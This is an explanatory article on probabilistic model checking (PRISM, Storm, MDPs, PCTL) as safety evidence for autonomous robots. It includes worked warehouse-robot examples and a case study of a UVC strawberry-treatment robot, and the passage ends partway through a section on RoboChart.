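# Probabilistic model checking as safety evidence for autonomous systems: methods, cases and reception

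## What is a safety certificate from probabilistic model checking?

Probabilistic model checking is a computer science technique for calculating how likely a system is to cause a precisely defined event, such as finishing a mission, running out of battery or hitting somebody. A program called a model checker calculates this probability from a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. Engineers have applied the technique to aircraft collision avoidance logic, drones, robots, road vehicles and spacecraft, and have offered the results as evidence that these systems are safe enough to use.

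A typical safety claim is that a warehouse robot collides on at most one mission in a thousand. The robot's maker could support this claim by running several thousand missions and counting collisions, or by simulating the missions on a computer. With probabilistic model checking, the maker would instead write a model of the robot, the warehouse and the people who walk through it, assign a probability to each uncertain event, and calculate the chance of a collision. The term "safety certificate" has four quite different uses in this field, so whether a result of 0.001 or less gives the robot one depends on which use is meant.

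### Four things called a certificate

In law, and usually in engineering, a certificate is an authority's official decision that a system may be used. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as an independent body's determination of whether a system complies with the regulations. The body usually works from standards, in which panels of experts explain how to prove compliance. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, stress that this assessment is legal, not scientific. An approved system may still be unsafe, because approval means that the system legally counts as "safe enough" and that the risk of deploying it is acceptable. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues point out that most of the standards contain little about uncertainty or autonomy (a system's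 making and acting on its own decisions without human supervision), so an authority that wants to approve an autonomous system has little guidance.

A study with a probabilistic model checker produces assurance evidence, which is a result offered in support of a claim that a system is safe enough. The engineers or researchers who built the model produce this evidence, and no authority has to accept it. It belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case also records the assumptions behind the argument, including the many behind a calculated probability. Various technical standards use safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of applications, describes how the method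 can help to assess these levels. In an early example from the survey, engineers checked two contrasting airbag designs against the relevant safety standards and then traced the causes of the violations. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) is a typical piece of such evidence for a robot. It presents a model of the robot, its machine-learning perception and the people near it, with two formal properties to check. Such evidence supports a conclusion about the model but does not authorise anyone to deploy the robot.

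A proof certificate is much narrower. It is a small piece of data that a model checker outputs with its answer so that an independent program can confirm the answer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such certificates to answer the question "Who checks the model checker?" These certificates protect against bugs and rounding errors in the software, but a valid one can still accompany a completely wrong model of the robot.

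In self-certification, a system checks again, during operation, that it still meets its requirements. Robu, Flynn and Lane (2018), in *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation*, a letter to *Nature*, proposed requiring this of robots that inspect oil and gas equipment, monitor offshore wind turbines or maintain nuclear reactors. Such a robot would collect data as it worked and check them against its mission plan. Fisher, Collins and colleagues want the system to detect when it has left, or is about to leave, the bounds within which it was certified, and then take remedial action. Despite the name, they do not expect it to recertify itself.

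The warehouse robot with the 0.001 figure has a certificate in the sense of assurance evidence, and it may also have a proof certificate. Neither is an approval, which only an authority can grant.

### The model and the property

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates the mathematics behind the figure with a robot on a grid of three squares by two. Each square is a state the robot can be in. In one of them, the robot can choose to move east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. Labels mark the squares that matter, here as "goal" or "hazard".

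If the robot's action in each square is fixed, chance alone decides the result of each action, and the model is a Markov chain. A Markov chain consists of states and moves between them, where each move has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. The probabilities of longer events can be calculated from these. For example, if each attempt to go east leaves the robot in its square with probability 0.4, it is still there after three attempts with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, and has left with probability 0.936.

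A model that leaves the choices open is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function P that gives, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. A policy (also called a "strategy" or "scheduler") is a rule that settles every choice. It may depend on the whole history or only on the current state, and it may pick actions at random. If a policy depends only on the current state s and takes action a with probability π(a|s), the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a|s) × P(s′|s,a). These probabilities define a Markov chain.

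Only the current state counts, but the modeller can include in it whatever is relevant, such as the battery level, the position of the nearest person, or whether a sensor has failed. Each added detail can greatly increase the number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game with four fruit trees, one die and a raven, and even this model has around 22,500 states. A study of the Bluetooth protocol, mentioned in the 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, used models with more than ten billion states. Modellers have to simplify a realistic warehouse before they can check it, and deciding what to leave out is a large part of the work.

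The claim about the robot must be as exact as the model. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express properties such as "the probability of ever colliding is at most 0.001", which is written P≤0.001 [ F collision ], where F means "eventually". Other operators express "always" (G), "in the next state" (X) and "until" (U). Some operators can take a step limit, so F≤10 goal means reaching the goal within ten steps. The formula ¬hazard U goal describes a run in which the robot stays out of the hazard until it reaches the goal. The tools also accept extensions of PCTL for average quantities, such as the expected number of times the robot enters the hazard in its first 20 steps.

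For an MDP, the meaning of the probability also depends on who controls the choices the model leaves open. Parker (2019), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees*, distinguishes an adversarial view from a control view. On the adversarial view, the open choices are outside the designer's control, as with the movements of people, and the property has to hold under every policy. The model checker calculates the highest collision probability under any policy and compares it with 0.001. A maximum of 0.001 therefore covers anything the model allows the people in the warehouse to do. On the control view, the choices are the robot's own, and the model checker looks for a policy that keeps the probability low. A minimum of 0.001 is weaker evidence, since it shows only that some policy achieves that figure, and the real robot then has to follow that policy. When the robot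 and its surroundings both have open choices with opposing aims, the right model is a stochastic game, which treats them as separate players.

Several mature programs do these calculations, including PRISM, which began at the University of Birmingham and is now led from Oxford, and Storm, which originated at RWTH Aachen University. Both are open source. The user describes the system in a compact modelling language and states the property to check. The program works out all the states the model can reach, solves a set of equations over them, and returns a yes, a no or a number. It can also return the policy that attains the best or worst value. In the PRISM manual's introductory example, a random walk with eleven states, the tool confirms that the walk reaches its end with probability 1.

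### Why probabilities, and how the method differs from others

Ordinary model checking, which predates the probabilistic version, checks whether a formal model satisfies a formal property. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes three possible outcomes: the property holds, the property fails, or the computer runs out of time or memory. If the software is correct, the first two outcomes are definitive.

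For a robot among people, a yes-or-no answer to whether it could ever collide with someone is of limited use. The answer is almost certainly yes for good and bad robots alike, because the camera could miss a person on enough successive frames while the brakes are slow. Good robots differ from bad ones in how often they collide. Cameras and other sensors are noisy, motors do not always have the intended effect, and people step into the way. Outdoor robots also face wind and currents. Parker describes a project on underwater vehicles that combined models of battery use and equipment failure with models of the ocean and tides to estimate the risk of losing the vehicle.

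*Safe-ROS* (2025) sets out an architecture for robots in safety-critical work. Its model checker does not support probabilities, so the method could not fully verify components such as image processing and path planning. The paper attributes this to traditional model checking's assumption of deterministic behaviour. That explanation is slightly imprecise, because an ordinary model checker can handle a state with several possible successors but cannot assign probabilities to them.

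Testing has the great advantage of using the real machine, and for the warehouse robot it is a serious alternative to model checking. If the true probability of a collision on each mission is x, then the probability that n independent missions all pass without one is (1 − x)^n. At x = 0.001, this drops below 5 per cent once n reaches 2,995, so about three thousand clean missions under representative conditions would support the claim that x is below 0.001 at the customary 95 per cent confidence. A large operator could manage that, but testing is much less practical for rarer failures. Fisher, Collins and colleagues give the typical aviation requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) also note in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that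 engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, so the data on the old version no longer apply. A model can avoid this problem by calculating the probability of a rare disaster from more common events, such as a missed detection followed by a late stop, but only if it correctly represents how these events combine.

Simulation sits between the two. It runs a model many times and records what happens, and the model can be far more detailed than one a model checker could explore in full. Statistical model checking is a systematic form of simulation that draws sample runs, checks each against a formal property, and uses statistics to estimate how far the result can be trusted. Legay and Delahaye (2010) note in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method requires only that the system can be executed, even if it has infinitely many states, and that the runs are easy to spread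 over many computers. It can also give an estimate where no exact method exists. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) applies it to a class of timed models for which the exact question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

Sampling can require many runs. That paper calculates the number from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which in its standard form requires ln(2/α) / 2ε² runs to estimate the true probability to within ε with confidence 1 − α. Estimating the robot's collision probability to within 0.0005 at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 7.4 million runs. The formula is conservative for rare events, and a test that only checks whether the probability is above or below 0.001 can often stop much sooner. But such a test works badly when the true value is close to the threshold, as it may well be if the maker designed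 the robot to meet that requirement. Legay and Delahaye also warn that the basic method does not work for models with open choices. Each sample run must take one option at each choice, and sampling does not guarantee that it takes the worst one.

A numerical model checker avoids both problems because it covers every state and every policy in the model and calculates the probability to a stated precision instead of estimating it from a sample. But the model must be small and regular enough to fit in the computer's memory. Engineers often use the methods together, and PRISM includes a statistical mode alongside its numerical ones.

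### Where the method came from

The first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s. According to the 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, they were mainly meant to prove that randomised computer algorithms were correct, which had been hard to do by hand when several processes ran at once. PCTL followed in the 1990s, first for Markov chains and then for MDPs, partly to analyse the performance and reliability of computer networks. PRISM appeared around 2002, and Storm became open source in 2017 after five years of development. The survey sorts roughly 400 application papers from PRISM's bibliography by subject and year, and reports a clear recent trend from checking finished designs towards generating policies that meet the specification from the outset. The change is most visible in robotics. MDPs were already widely used in robot planning, so the same model could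 be used to find a policy and to calculate how safe it was.

### The result holds for the model

The result of this calculation assumes that the model accurately reflects how the real system behaves, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an inherent problem of most, if not all, formal verification. On the small grid, the robot had a 0.6 chance of moving east on each attempt, and so a 6.4 per cent chance of being stuck after three attempts. If the floor is dustier than the modeller thought and the true chance is 0.5, the robot is stuck 12.5 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often, even though the original calculation was correct for the model.

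An omission from the model is harder to find than a wrong number, which measurements can expose. If no state represents a person crouching behind a shelf, no policy or run in the model includes one, and the calculated collision probability is the same whether such people are rare or common. Fisher, Collins and colleagues consider it impossible to describe the real world accurately in a finite model, and they expect any simplification to be wrong somewhere and to need refinement. Zhao and colleagues allow that one might argue the model is fairly accurate for conventional systems. They think this is harder to argue for an autonomous robot in a changing environment, the kind of system whose maker most needs the calculated probability.

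## How is the probability calculated, and what can be certified?

A model with four states, small enough to solve by hand, can produce a figure like the warehouse robot's 0.001. At any moment the robot is moving, facing an obstacle, finished, or in a collision. In each step, a moving robot finishes its mission with probability 0.10, meets an obstacle with probability 0.01, and keeps moving with probability 0.89. A robot facing an obstacle detects it and starts moving again with probability 0.99, and otherwise collides. The mission ends when the robot finishes or collides, so it never leaves either state. The numbers are invented, but models of real robots work the same way.

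### The equations behind the figure

Let m be the probability that a moving robot collides at some point in the rest of its mission, and let q be the same probability for a robot facing an obstacle. Each depends on what may happen in the next step:

m = 0.89m + 0.01q

q = 0.99m + 0.01

Finishing adds nothing to the first equation because a finished robot cannot collide. The separate 0.01 in the second equation is the chance of missing the obstacle, which always leads to a collision. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.1001m = 0.0001, so m ≈ 0.000999 and q ≈ 0.011. A shortcut gives the same answer. A moving robot has a 0.10 chance of finishing next and a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 chance of meeting an obstacle and hitting it. Otherwise it ends up moving again, with the same chances as before, so on average 0.0001/0.1001 of missions, or one in 1,001, end in a collision.

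The property P≤0.001 [ F collision ] only just holds, so uncertainty about the detection rate matters a great deal. If the robot detects obstacles with probability 0.985 instead of 0.99, m rises to about 0.0015 and the property fails. The lowest detection rate at which the property holds is about 0.98999, and distinguishing a camera with that rate from one with a rate of 0.99 would take hundreds of millions of trials.

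The same method works for any Markov chain. Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching a target state, such as a collision, from state s. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is a target state
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a target state
- x(s) = Σ P(s′|s) × x(s′) for every other state, where the sum runs over all possible next states s′

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state. Before doing any arithmetic, the model checker searches the graph of possible moves to find the states with probability 0. It needs this step because a finished robot stays finished, so the third rule would give the equation x = x for that state, which any number satisfies.

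### Adding a choice of speed

Suppose the robot can also drive slowly, and a person or program chooses its speed at each move. In slow mode, it still meets an obstacle with probability 0.01 per step, but it detects obstacles with probability 0.999 and finishes with probability 0.05 per step. The obstacle state splits in two, because the detection rate depends on how fast the robot was going when it met the obstacle. The model is now an MDP with five states.

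A robot that always drives slowly collides with probability 0.00001 / 0.05001 ≈ 0.0002, about a fifth of the fast robot's risk. It takes about twice as long and so meets about twice as many obstacles, but it is only a tenth as likely to miss each one.

A policy could also switch between the speeds, for example by driving fast for five steps and then slowing down, or by tossing a coin at each move. There are infinitely many such policies, but none has a collision probability above 0.000999 or below 0.0002. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, a survey by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, explains that in a finite MDP some policy attains the maximum probability of reaching a target while always taking the same action in the same state, and that the same is true of the minimum. Our robot has only two policies of this kind, always fast and always slow. A model with two actions in each of a hundred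 states has 2^100 of them, far too many to try one by one.

The model checker avoids trying them by building the choice into the equation:

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) × x(s′)

This is a form of the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who introduced MDPs in 1957 with a problem about when to inspect and repair a machine. For the robot it becomes:

m = max { 0.89m + 0.01q_fast, 0.94m + 0.01q_slow }

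where q_fast = 0.99m + 0.01 and q_slow = 0.999m + 0.001. The solution is m ≈ 0.000999, with the fast option giving the larger value. Replacing max with min gives the minimum of 0.0002, with the slow option giving the smaller value. For a minimum, the model checker also sets x(s) to 0 wherever some policy can avoid the target for ever.

### Value iteration

The usual way to solve these equations is value iteration, which *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes as the default in both PRISM and Storm. The program starts with a value of 1 for every target state and 0 for every other state. It puts these values into the right-hand side of the equations to get new ones, and repeats. For the fast robot, m is 0 after one round, 0.0001 after two, 0.00061 after ten, 0.00086 after twenty and 0.00099 after fifty.

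The value after k rounds is the probability of a collision within k steps, so a property with a limit of k steps needs only k rounds. For a property without a limit, the program needs a rule for stopping once the values are close enough to the answer. The values approach the answer from below, so stopping too early underestimates the probability of a collision. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that until about a decade ago, the standard version of this method in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping.

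The Gauss-Seidel variant of value iteration uses each new value as soon as it is available rather than waiting for the next round, which usually makes it faster, according to *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025). Policy iteration starts from some policy and improves it until no further improvement is possible. Linear programming treats the equations as an optimisation problem and can give exact answers. It takes polynomial time, while the other methods can take exponential time in the worst case, but in practice it often performs worse than they do once a model has more than a few thousand states. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026) compared the methods on three sets of benchmark models with two model checkers. It recommends value iteration as a sensible default, including an "optimistic" variant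 that guesses an upper bound and then checks it, but finds other methods preferable in particular settings.

### Verifying a controller and synthesising one

Verification checks a property under every policy, while synthesis looks for one policy that satisfies it. The difference matters for the robot with the weaker detector, which sees obstacles with probability 0.985 in fast mode, because the robot's collision probability is 0.0015 if it always drives fast and 0.0002 if it always drives slowly.

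If a human operator is free to choose any speed, the relevant figure is the maximum, 0.0015, and the robot fails the requirement of 0.001. It also fails if its designers have already written a controller that always drives fast. In that case the model is an ordinary Markov chain, and the model checker evaluates it. But if the designers ask the model checker for a policy that meets the requirement, it can return "drive slowly at every move", which has a collision probability of 0.0002. With the original detector they would not need to control the speed, since even the maximum is below 0.001.

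For properties like this one, a synthesised policy is a list with one action for each state. As Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues point out in *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, engineers can load the list back into PRISM to build the resulting Markov chain and check further properties of the same policy.

Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, compared a fixed controller with a synthesised one for a drone that searches a seven-by-four grid for two objects. The fixed controller sweeps the grid row by row and returns to base to recharge when the battery falls to a set level. For the synthesised controller, they left the timing of recharging open and had PRISM find the policy with the shortest expected mission time. Across six layouts, this policy cut the expected mission time by between 39 and 60 per cent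 and raised the probability of success from around 0.95 to around 0.98. It recharged the drone when it was close to base instead of waiting for the battery to run low.

Part of that gain may be an artefact of the model. The objects had fixed positions in each layout, so the policy could time recharging around objects the drone had not yet found. When Giaquinta and colleagues used PRISM to choose the search path as well, the same problem would have made flying straight to the objects the best path. They therefore gave every unexplored square the same chance of containing an object, equal to the number of objects left divided by the number of unexplored squares.

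They also had to remove a different kind of open choice, the duration of each action, which was uncertain and which they had left open in the fixed-controller model. An MDP does not distinguish such choices from the controller's own, so a search for the shortest mission would have selected favourable flight times as if the drone could control them. A stochastic game can keep the two kinds of choice separate, but the tools for games could not handle models of this size.

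A policy for an MDP can use anything in the state, including facts that no sensor measures. The PRISM manual gives an example in which a policy must guess a hidden number that is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In an ordinary MDP, the policy can depend on the number itself, so the guess can always be right. If it can't, the best policy is to always guess 3, which is right with probability 0.6. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, restricts policies to what the system can observe. This makes the calculation much harder, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for some core properties. Tools can therefore only compute lower and upper bounds on the true value.

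Synthesis can also produce a policy that meets the specification but is useless. If the warehouse robot had a third option, to stand still, it could minimise its collision probability by never moving. The calculated minimum would be exactly 0, but the robot would deliver no goods. The specification therefore has to cover what the robot must achieve as well as what it must avoid.

### What kinds of property can it check?

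With a limit added, any of the properties below can be the claim in a piece of assurance evidence. The values are for the robot with the original detector. P=? is a query for the probability itself instead of a yes or no. Dealing with an obstacle counts as one step.

| Property | Formula | Plain reading | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded failure probability | P≤0.001 [ F collision ] | The chance of ever colliding is at most 0.001 | True (0.000999) | True (0.0002) |
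| Goal while avoiding a hazard | P=? [ ¬obstacle U finished ] | The chance of finishing without meeting any obstacle | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Deadline | P=? [ F≤20 finished ] | The chance of finishing within 20 steps | 0.875 | 0.638 |
| Expected time | R{"steps"}=? [ F (finished ∨ collision) ] | The average number of steps until the mission ends | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| Conditional probability | P=? [ F collision ] / P=? [ F obstacle ] | The chance of colliding, given that the robot meets at least one obstacle | 0.011 | 0.0012 |

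A limit on the probability of failure is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. The robot with the weaker detector fails the limit of 0.001 for a whole mission, but its probability of colliding in the first ten steps is 0.00091, so it satisfies P≤0.001 [ F≤10 collision ]. Studies of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X also use properties of this kind to bound the probability of a near mid-air collision.

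The definition of "hazard" matters just as much. The slow robot is much less likely to hit an obstacle but more likely to encounter one, because it spends longer on the floor. If "hazard" meant coming close to a person, the fast robot would appear safer. The operator U also requires the robot to reach its goal eventually, so a robot that stands still for ever does not satisfy it. PRISM also has a weaker operator, W, which is satisfied if the robot either reaches its goal safely or stays out of the hazard for ever.

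Deadlines can apply to unwanted events as well as to finishing a task. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) checks about 55 properties of a group of robots, including the probability that at least two of them enter the amber zone of a fire exit within T steps. With a deadline or budget, the best policy may need to track the time or money left. Baier and colleagues describe a choice between an expensive option that certainly reaches the goal and a cheap one that may reach it at once or get stuck forever. The best policy chooses the expensive option if the remaining budget covers it, and the cheap one otherwise.

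To calculate an expected value, the modeller attaches a number to each state or action, and the model checker adds these up along each path. The numbers are called rewards, even when they measure something undesirable, such as energy use. A reward of 1 per step gives the expected time. If a fast step uses three units of energy and a slow step uses one, the fast robot uses about 30 units per mission and the slow robot about 20, although the slow mission lasts twice as long.

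The formula in the table counts the steps until the robot finishes or collides. The more obvious formula R{"steps"}=? [ F finished ] returns infinity, because PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. The example query R=? [ F "success" ] in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) would also return infinity for any mission that can fail.

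An average also does not show how often bad cases occur. The fast robot takes about ten steps on average, but one mission in eight takes more than twenty. For a battery, a quantile is often more useful. This is the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. The fast robot needs 46 steps to have a 99 per cent chance of finishing.

Conditional probabilities are useful for studying rare situations. The fast robot's figure of 0.011 describes how well it copes once it has met an obstacle, regardless of how often that happens. In a Markov chain, the model checker simply divides one probability by another. The numerator in the table doesn't mention the obstacle because every collision involves one. In an MDP the division does not work, because the policy that maximises the numerator may not minimise the denominator. Baier and colleagues get round this by preparing the model and then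 adding moves that send the system back to the start when it reaches a state from which it may never meet the condition. This discards the runs that do not meet the condition and shares out their probability among those that do.

Finally, designers often want several things at once. PRISM accepts queries such as:

multi(R{"steps"}min=? [ C ], P≤0.0005 [ F collision ])

This query finds the shortest average mission length among all policies with a collision probability of at most 0.0005. C stands for the total over the whole mission. Always driving fast breaks the limit, and always driving slowly takes 20.2 steps. The answer is 16.4 steps. One policy that achieves this picks a speed at random for the whole mission, driving fast on about 38 per cent of missions and slowly on the rest. The collision probability is then 0.0005 on average, but it is still 0.001 on every fast mission, and people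 who work near the robot might reasonably object to that. If the query sets no limit on either quantity, PRISM calculates the Pareto curve, which is the set of best compromises between them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show such a curve for a mobile robot that must balance collision avoidance, reaching its target and energy use.

Engineers can also combine these forms. In an example from the PRISM manual, a state is safe if the system can return to base within ten time units with probability at least 0.99, and the model checker computes the probability of always staying in safe states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express tasks such as "inspect all three sensors, in any order, while avoiding X", an example from the 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues. To check such a property, the model checker builds a state machine that tracks progress through the task and combines it with the model.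 This adds states, and complicated formulas can add a very large number of them.

### How the number of states grows

The five-state model leaves out the robot's position, its battery and the people around it. Adding a floor of 100 squares, a battery with 50 levels and one person who can stand on any square gives up to 5 × 100 × 50 × 100 = 2.5 million states. A second person raises this to 250 million. Storing one eight-byte number for each of those states takes two gigabytes, and storing the moves between them takes more. If the robot also has to remember which of 20 shelves it has visited, the count grows by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The model checker leaves out combinations that can never occur, but the number of states usually still grows exponentially with the number of details, a problem called state-space explosion.

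The drone study by Giaquinta and colleagues shows how quickly a model can grow. When they let PRISM choose the search path, the model had to record which squares the drone had explored. With one object to find, a four-by-four grid gave 403,298 states, five by four gave 5.3 million and six by four gave 64.5 million. Each extra column adds four squares that are either explored or unexplored. This multiplies the possible combinations by 16, which roughly explains why the model grew by a factor of 12 or 13 each time. With two objects, the model of the largest grid had 149,723,921 states, and PRISM took eight and a half minutes to solve it. A real warehouse would need many more than that grid's 24 squares.

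Baier and colleagues report tests of Storm on a standard set of MDPs, all models of randomised distributed algorithms. When Storm listed every state explicitly, the largest model it could build and solve within 10,000 seconds had about 130 million states.

Symbolic methods store regular models more compactly. They typically use a multi-terminal binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in a number and stores identical parts only once. If a person in the warehouse walks in the same way whatever the robot's battery level, the diagram can store the rule for walking once instead of 50 times. For certain classes of system, symbolic methods can build and check models with up to 10^30 states in seconds. Diagrams are less effective for storing the results, because almost every state may have a different probability, which leaves few identical parts. Hybrid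 methods therefore store the model as a diagram and the results as an ordinary list. In the same tests, Storm's hybrid method solved a model with two billion states in 26 minutes.

Another approach, called bisimulation minimisation, merges states that behave identically, without changing the answer. If two people in the warehouse follow the same rules, it does not matter which of them is by the door and which is by the shelves, so the model needs only about half as many states. In the Storm tests, merging shrank some models by a factor of up to 10,000, but for others it ran out of time or memory.

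Abstraction goes further and groups states that behave differently. The 50 battery levels might become "enough" and "low". A robot with "enough" charge might have plenty left or be about to drop to "low". The abstract model can't distinguish these cases, so the calculation allows for both and uses the worse one. The highest collision probability in the abstract model is then at least as high as in the detailed one, so if the abstract model meets the limit, the detailed model does too. If the abstract model fails, the groups may just be too coarse, and the program can split them and try again. Some methods calculate both a lower and an upper bound, which show how much precision was lost by grouping. In an extreme case that Baier and colleagues cite, a handmade abstraction reduced a model of a queue from 10^278 states to 1.2 million and kept the result accurate to six decimal places.

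These guarantees relate one model to another, but modellers make many simplifications before a detailed model exists. Giaquinta and colleagues cut one of their models from 24.3 million states to 11.8 million, partly by treating the drone's flight back to base as a single move along a shortest path. This is sensible for estimating mission time, but the model then omits anything that might happen to the drone on the way back.

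## How does the result become evidence in a safety case?

A calculated probability becomes safety evidence when engineers use it to support a claim in a safety case. They first identify a hazard, decide how rare it has to be, model the machine and its surroundings, write the requirement as a formal property, and run the model checker. The model checker works only on the model and the property, so it cannot detect a mistake in any of the other steps.

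Mustafa Adam and colleagues at the University of York, two Norwegian universities and the company Saga Robotics go through most of this chain in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*. The robot shines ultraviolet (UVC) light on strawberry plants to control powdery mildew, a fungal disease, without chemicals, but the light harms human eyes. It treats the plants weekly, at night, and may meet field workers, visitors, children or animals.

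### The hazard and the requirement

Adam and colleagues took their hazard from an earlier project, MeSAPro, which had listed the ways the robot could fail and the consequences of each. In the entry they chose, the robot is at the end of a row and a worker approaches from the side. The robot detects the worker only when they are less than 3.6 metres away, switches off the lamp too late, and injures them.

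Engineers usually rank such hazards in a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and probability on the other. MeSAPro rated this one "critical" and "probable", which made it an obvious candidate for closer study. A safety case for the whole robot would have to cover every other hazard too, including those that arise when it moves between fields. Later calculations will not reveal a hazard that the hazard analysis missed.

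The next step is to decide what probability is tolerable. For the warehouse robot, the limit was one collision in a thousand missions. Adam and colleagues write that the probability must be "sufficiently low", without setting a numerical limit, and that reducing the risk tenfold would make it tolerable. Because this requirement is relative, whether it is strict enough depends on the initial risk.

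### The model and its inputs

The model divides the space around the robot into a red zone (up to 3 metres), a yellow zone (3 to 7 metres) and a green zone (beyond 7 metres). A person counts as injured if they enter the red zone while the robot is changing rows. This is cautious, because real injury also depends on how long the exposure lasts. However, the model is too generous about late detection. If someone is first detected at 3.3 metres, the model counts this as a detection in the yellow zone, but the hazard analysis classes it as too late.

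Three state machines, which are diagrams of states and the moves between them, describe the robot, its detector and the person:

- The robot alternates between driving along a row and changing rows, in a ratio such as 10 to 1, and pauses if the detector reports someone in the green or yellow zone.
- The detector, which could be a 3D camera, a laser scanner or both, reports nobody, a person in the green zone or a person in the yellow zone.
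- The person starts out of range and can move through the green and yellow zones to the red one.

A fourth machine passes clock ticks to the other three. Together they form a Markov chain, in which the person's movements have fixed probabilities. Adam and colleagues varied these probabilities to represent three kinds of people:

| Kind of person | Enters the green zone | Goes on to yellow | Goes on to red |
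|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate (determined to reach the robot) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less aware | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

They also compared three detectors. The high-performance one detects a person with probability 0.99 in both zones. The normal one does so with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone, where people are closer and easier to see. The third is broken or absent.

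All of these numbers are assumptions. The study reports no measurements of how workers behave near the robot or how often a real detector misses them, and it does not compare its results with real encounters. Saga Robotics contributed expertise through its employee Robert Morris, a co-author who is thanked in the paper for guidance on hazards and safety. The effect of the robot's lights and sirens is supposed to be included in the probabilities that people approach, rather than modelled separately, so the model cannot show how well these warnings work.

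Even the deliberate person may not be the worst case. Someone who waited nearby until the robot began to change rows might be more likely to be in the red zone at the wrong moment. A Markov decision process that left the person's movements open would also cover this behaviour.

### The property and the result

The study's main property, in slightly simplified notation, is:

P=? [ F (human in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t) ]

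This is the probability that the person is in danger at step t, whereas a farmer probably wants to know the probability that the robot injures someone during a night's work. If the answer were 0.01 at each of 50 steps, the probability of danger at some point could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5, depending on how much the runs that are dangerous at different steps overlap. The study doesn't give the length of a step in seconds, so nobody can convert its results into a rate per hour.

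The calculated probability of injury was above 0.1 with no working detector and above 0.01 with the normal detector. Adam and colleagues describe this as a tenfold reduction in risk, which they equate with safety integrity level (SIL) 1. They report a hundredfold reduction for the high-performance detector, which they equate with SIL 2. In the standard they use, IEC 61508, SIL 1 covers reductions of 10 to 100 times and SIL 2 covers 100 to 1,000 times for safety functions that act only when needed. Both results are therefore at the bottom of their levels, and a slightly worse detector would not reach the same level. The standard also has requirements for how engineers design and develop the system, which no calculated probability can satisfy.

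The factors of 10 and 100 are hard to reproduce with simple arithmetic. If each detector had one independent chance to notice the person in each zone, the normal one would miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent of people, a less than sixfold reduction. The high-performance one would miss 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The timing in the model, such as how many steps a person spends in each zone and how soon the robot reacts, must therefore have a large effect. A reviewer would want to see which details produce the published factors.

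The design advice is to invest in a better detector, because making people more aware reduced the risk but not to an acceptable level. This conclusion also depends on timing. On a single direct approach, an aware person reaches the red zone with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, while a deliberate person always reaches it. That thirteenfold difference is larger than the reduction from the normal detector. Awareness probably helps less in the full model because a hesitant person who stays nearby can move closer at a later step. Saga Robotics or a farmer could observe whether real workers stay nearby or walk away.

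The study's model is intended for teams choosing sensors at an early stage. They can use it to compare options, find out which numbers matter, and estimate roughly how good a detector would have to be. To claim SIL 2 for an actual robot, a team would need to show that its detector is that good in a real tunnel at night. Adam and colleagues leave to future work both validating the detector in operation and monitoring the injury property while the robot runs.

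### From RoboChart diagrams to PRISM

Adam and colleagues drew their state machines in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and its companion program RoboTool generated the PRISM model. RoboChart resembles the state diagrams that many robot engineers already use, but it has precise rules for what each diagram means. An arrow between two states can carry an event that triggers the move, a condition that must hold, and an action to perform.

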